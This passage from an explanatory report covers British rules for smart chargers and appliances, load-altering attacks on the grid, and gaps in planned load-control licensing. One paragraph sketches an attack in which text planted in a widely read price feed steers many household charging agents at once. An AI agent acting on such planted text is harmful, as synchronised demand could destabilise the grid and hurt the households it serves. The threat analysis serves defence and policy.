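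Detection is difficult because grid operators don't continuously monitor home chargers, and a malicious change can look like normal demand, as *Public Plug-in Electric Vehicles + Grid Data* (2019) points out. Using public data on chargers and the grid in Manhattan, that study concluded that there were too few electric cars at the time for its attack to work, but that this would change as the number grew. *Data-Driven Detection and Identification of IoT-Enabled Load-Altering Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) looks at how an operator could detect and locate an attack from its effects on the grid. In *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018), Soltan and colleagues proposed that operators prepare for attacks by running generators in a way that leaves enough spare capacity on power lines to absorb a sudden change.

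Mirai, a malicious program that spread in 2016, controlled up to 600,000 devices, mostly low-power ones such as cameras and routers. The same number of 2 kW air conditioners would draw 1.2 GW. Britain's grid operator normally plans for the sudden loss of somewhat more than that, though an attacker could also switch the load on and off repeatedly. Mirai got into devices through factory-set passwords. Britain's charger rules now forbid manufacturers from setting the same password on more than one charger.

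Agents could give attackers another method. An attacker who plants text in a source that many agents read, such as a popular price feed, may not need to break into any chargers. The random delay would still slow the effect, unless the agents also had permission to cancel the delay.

### Planned rules for appliances and the firms that control them

The British government wants homes and businesses to be able to shift 10 to 12 GW of demand by 2030, up from about 2.5 GW in 2023. It is therefore preparing two more sets of rules, one for appliances and one for the companies that control them.

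The government consulted on draft rules for appliances in December 2025. They would bring chargers, electric heating and home batteries into a single framework, with requirements for security and grid stability (UK government). Certain electric heating appliances would also need smart controls. Under the UK government's *Draft Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, some duties would start six months after the regulations are made, and others on 31 December 2027.

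BEAMA, a trade body for equipment makers, has called for keeping the random delay to a minimum. A shorter delay would be reasonable if drivers naturally started charging at different times. That argument weakens as more homes use agents, because agents that follow the same prices would need the delay more than people do to spread out their start times.

The rules for companies would require a "load control" licence. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), published in August, explains which messages count as control:

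| Message | Example | Does sending it count as load control? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Stop charging until midnight" | Yes |
| Constraint | "Use no more than 5 kW between 17:00 and 19:00" | Yes |
| Incentive | Tonight's electricity prices | No, if the appliance decides how to respond |

A company that only publishes prices would therefore need no licence, even if a million chargers respond to them in the same minute.

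The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has also proposed an exemption for load control that only benefits the consumer. According to its notice of proposed exemptions (2026), the exemption would not cover companies that trade on the wholesale electricity market or provide services to grid operators. It also would not cover a company with a contract to let such a trader or service provider use the load control.

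Many household agents would probably qualify for this exemption, because an agent that charges the car cheaply works for its owner and sells nothing to the grid. But if one developer's agents controlled a million chargers, they could switch 7 GW without a licence, over 20 times the department's 300 MW threshold for stricter cyber-security duties on licensed firms. By contrast, a company that sells the flexibility of 130 chargers, or about 1 MW, could need a licence unless the government also exempts small firms. The developer of an agent that commits a home's battery to an aggregator, as the Vienna group's prototype does, might also need a licence.

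The department argues that control for the consumer's benefit needs less oversight because it doesn't provide services to the electricity system, and that licensing it could discourage useful products. This makes sense for a thermostat that saves one household money, but the department overlooks synchronised demand. The grid's frequency depends on the total load, regardless of why each appliance switched on. The planned appliance rules could partly address this if they require random delays in heat pumps and batteries as well as chargers.

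Licensed firms would have to use trusted data to check the likely effects of their commands on appliances and the grid. This "load control check" is the planned duty that most directly addresses synchronised commands. Some companies objected that they can't foresee every "unintended or adverse" consequence. The department replied that firms would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, not prevent every problem. Those risks surely include giving a million appliances the same start time.

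In December 2026, no company needs a load control licence yet. Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) sets out how the regulator will run the scheme, but in August its application form was still waiting for legislation. The government's timetable, which depends on Parliament, is:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | The government presents the licence regulations to Parliament |
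| March 2027 | Applications open |
| March 2028 | Controlling loads without a licence or an exemption becomes an offence |
| September 2029 | Newly licensed firms must show that they meet the cyber-security standard, unless Ofgem gives them longer |

If Ofgem can't decide on an application during the transition period, the firm will automatically receive a licence. This prevents a backlog from shutting down legitimate services, but a company could then control thousands of homes before the regulator has finished checking whether it can do so safely.
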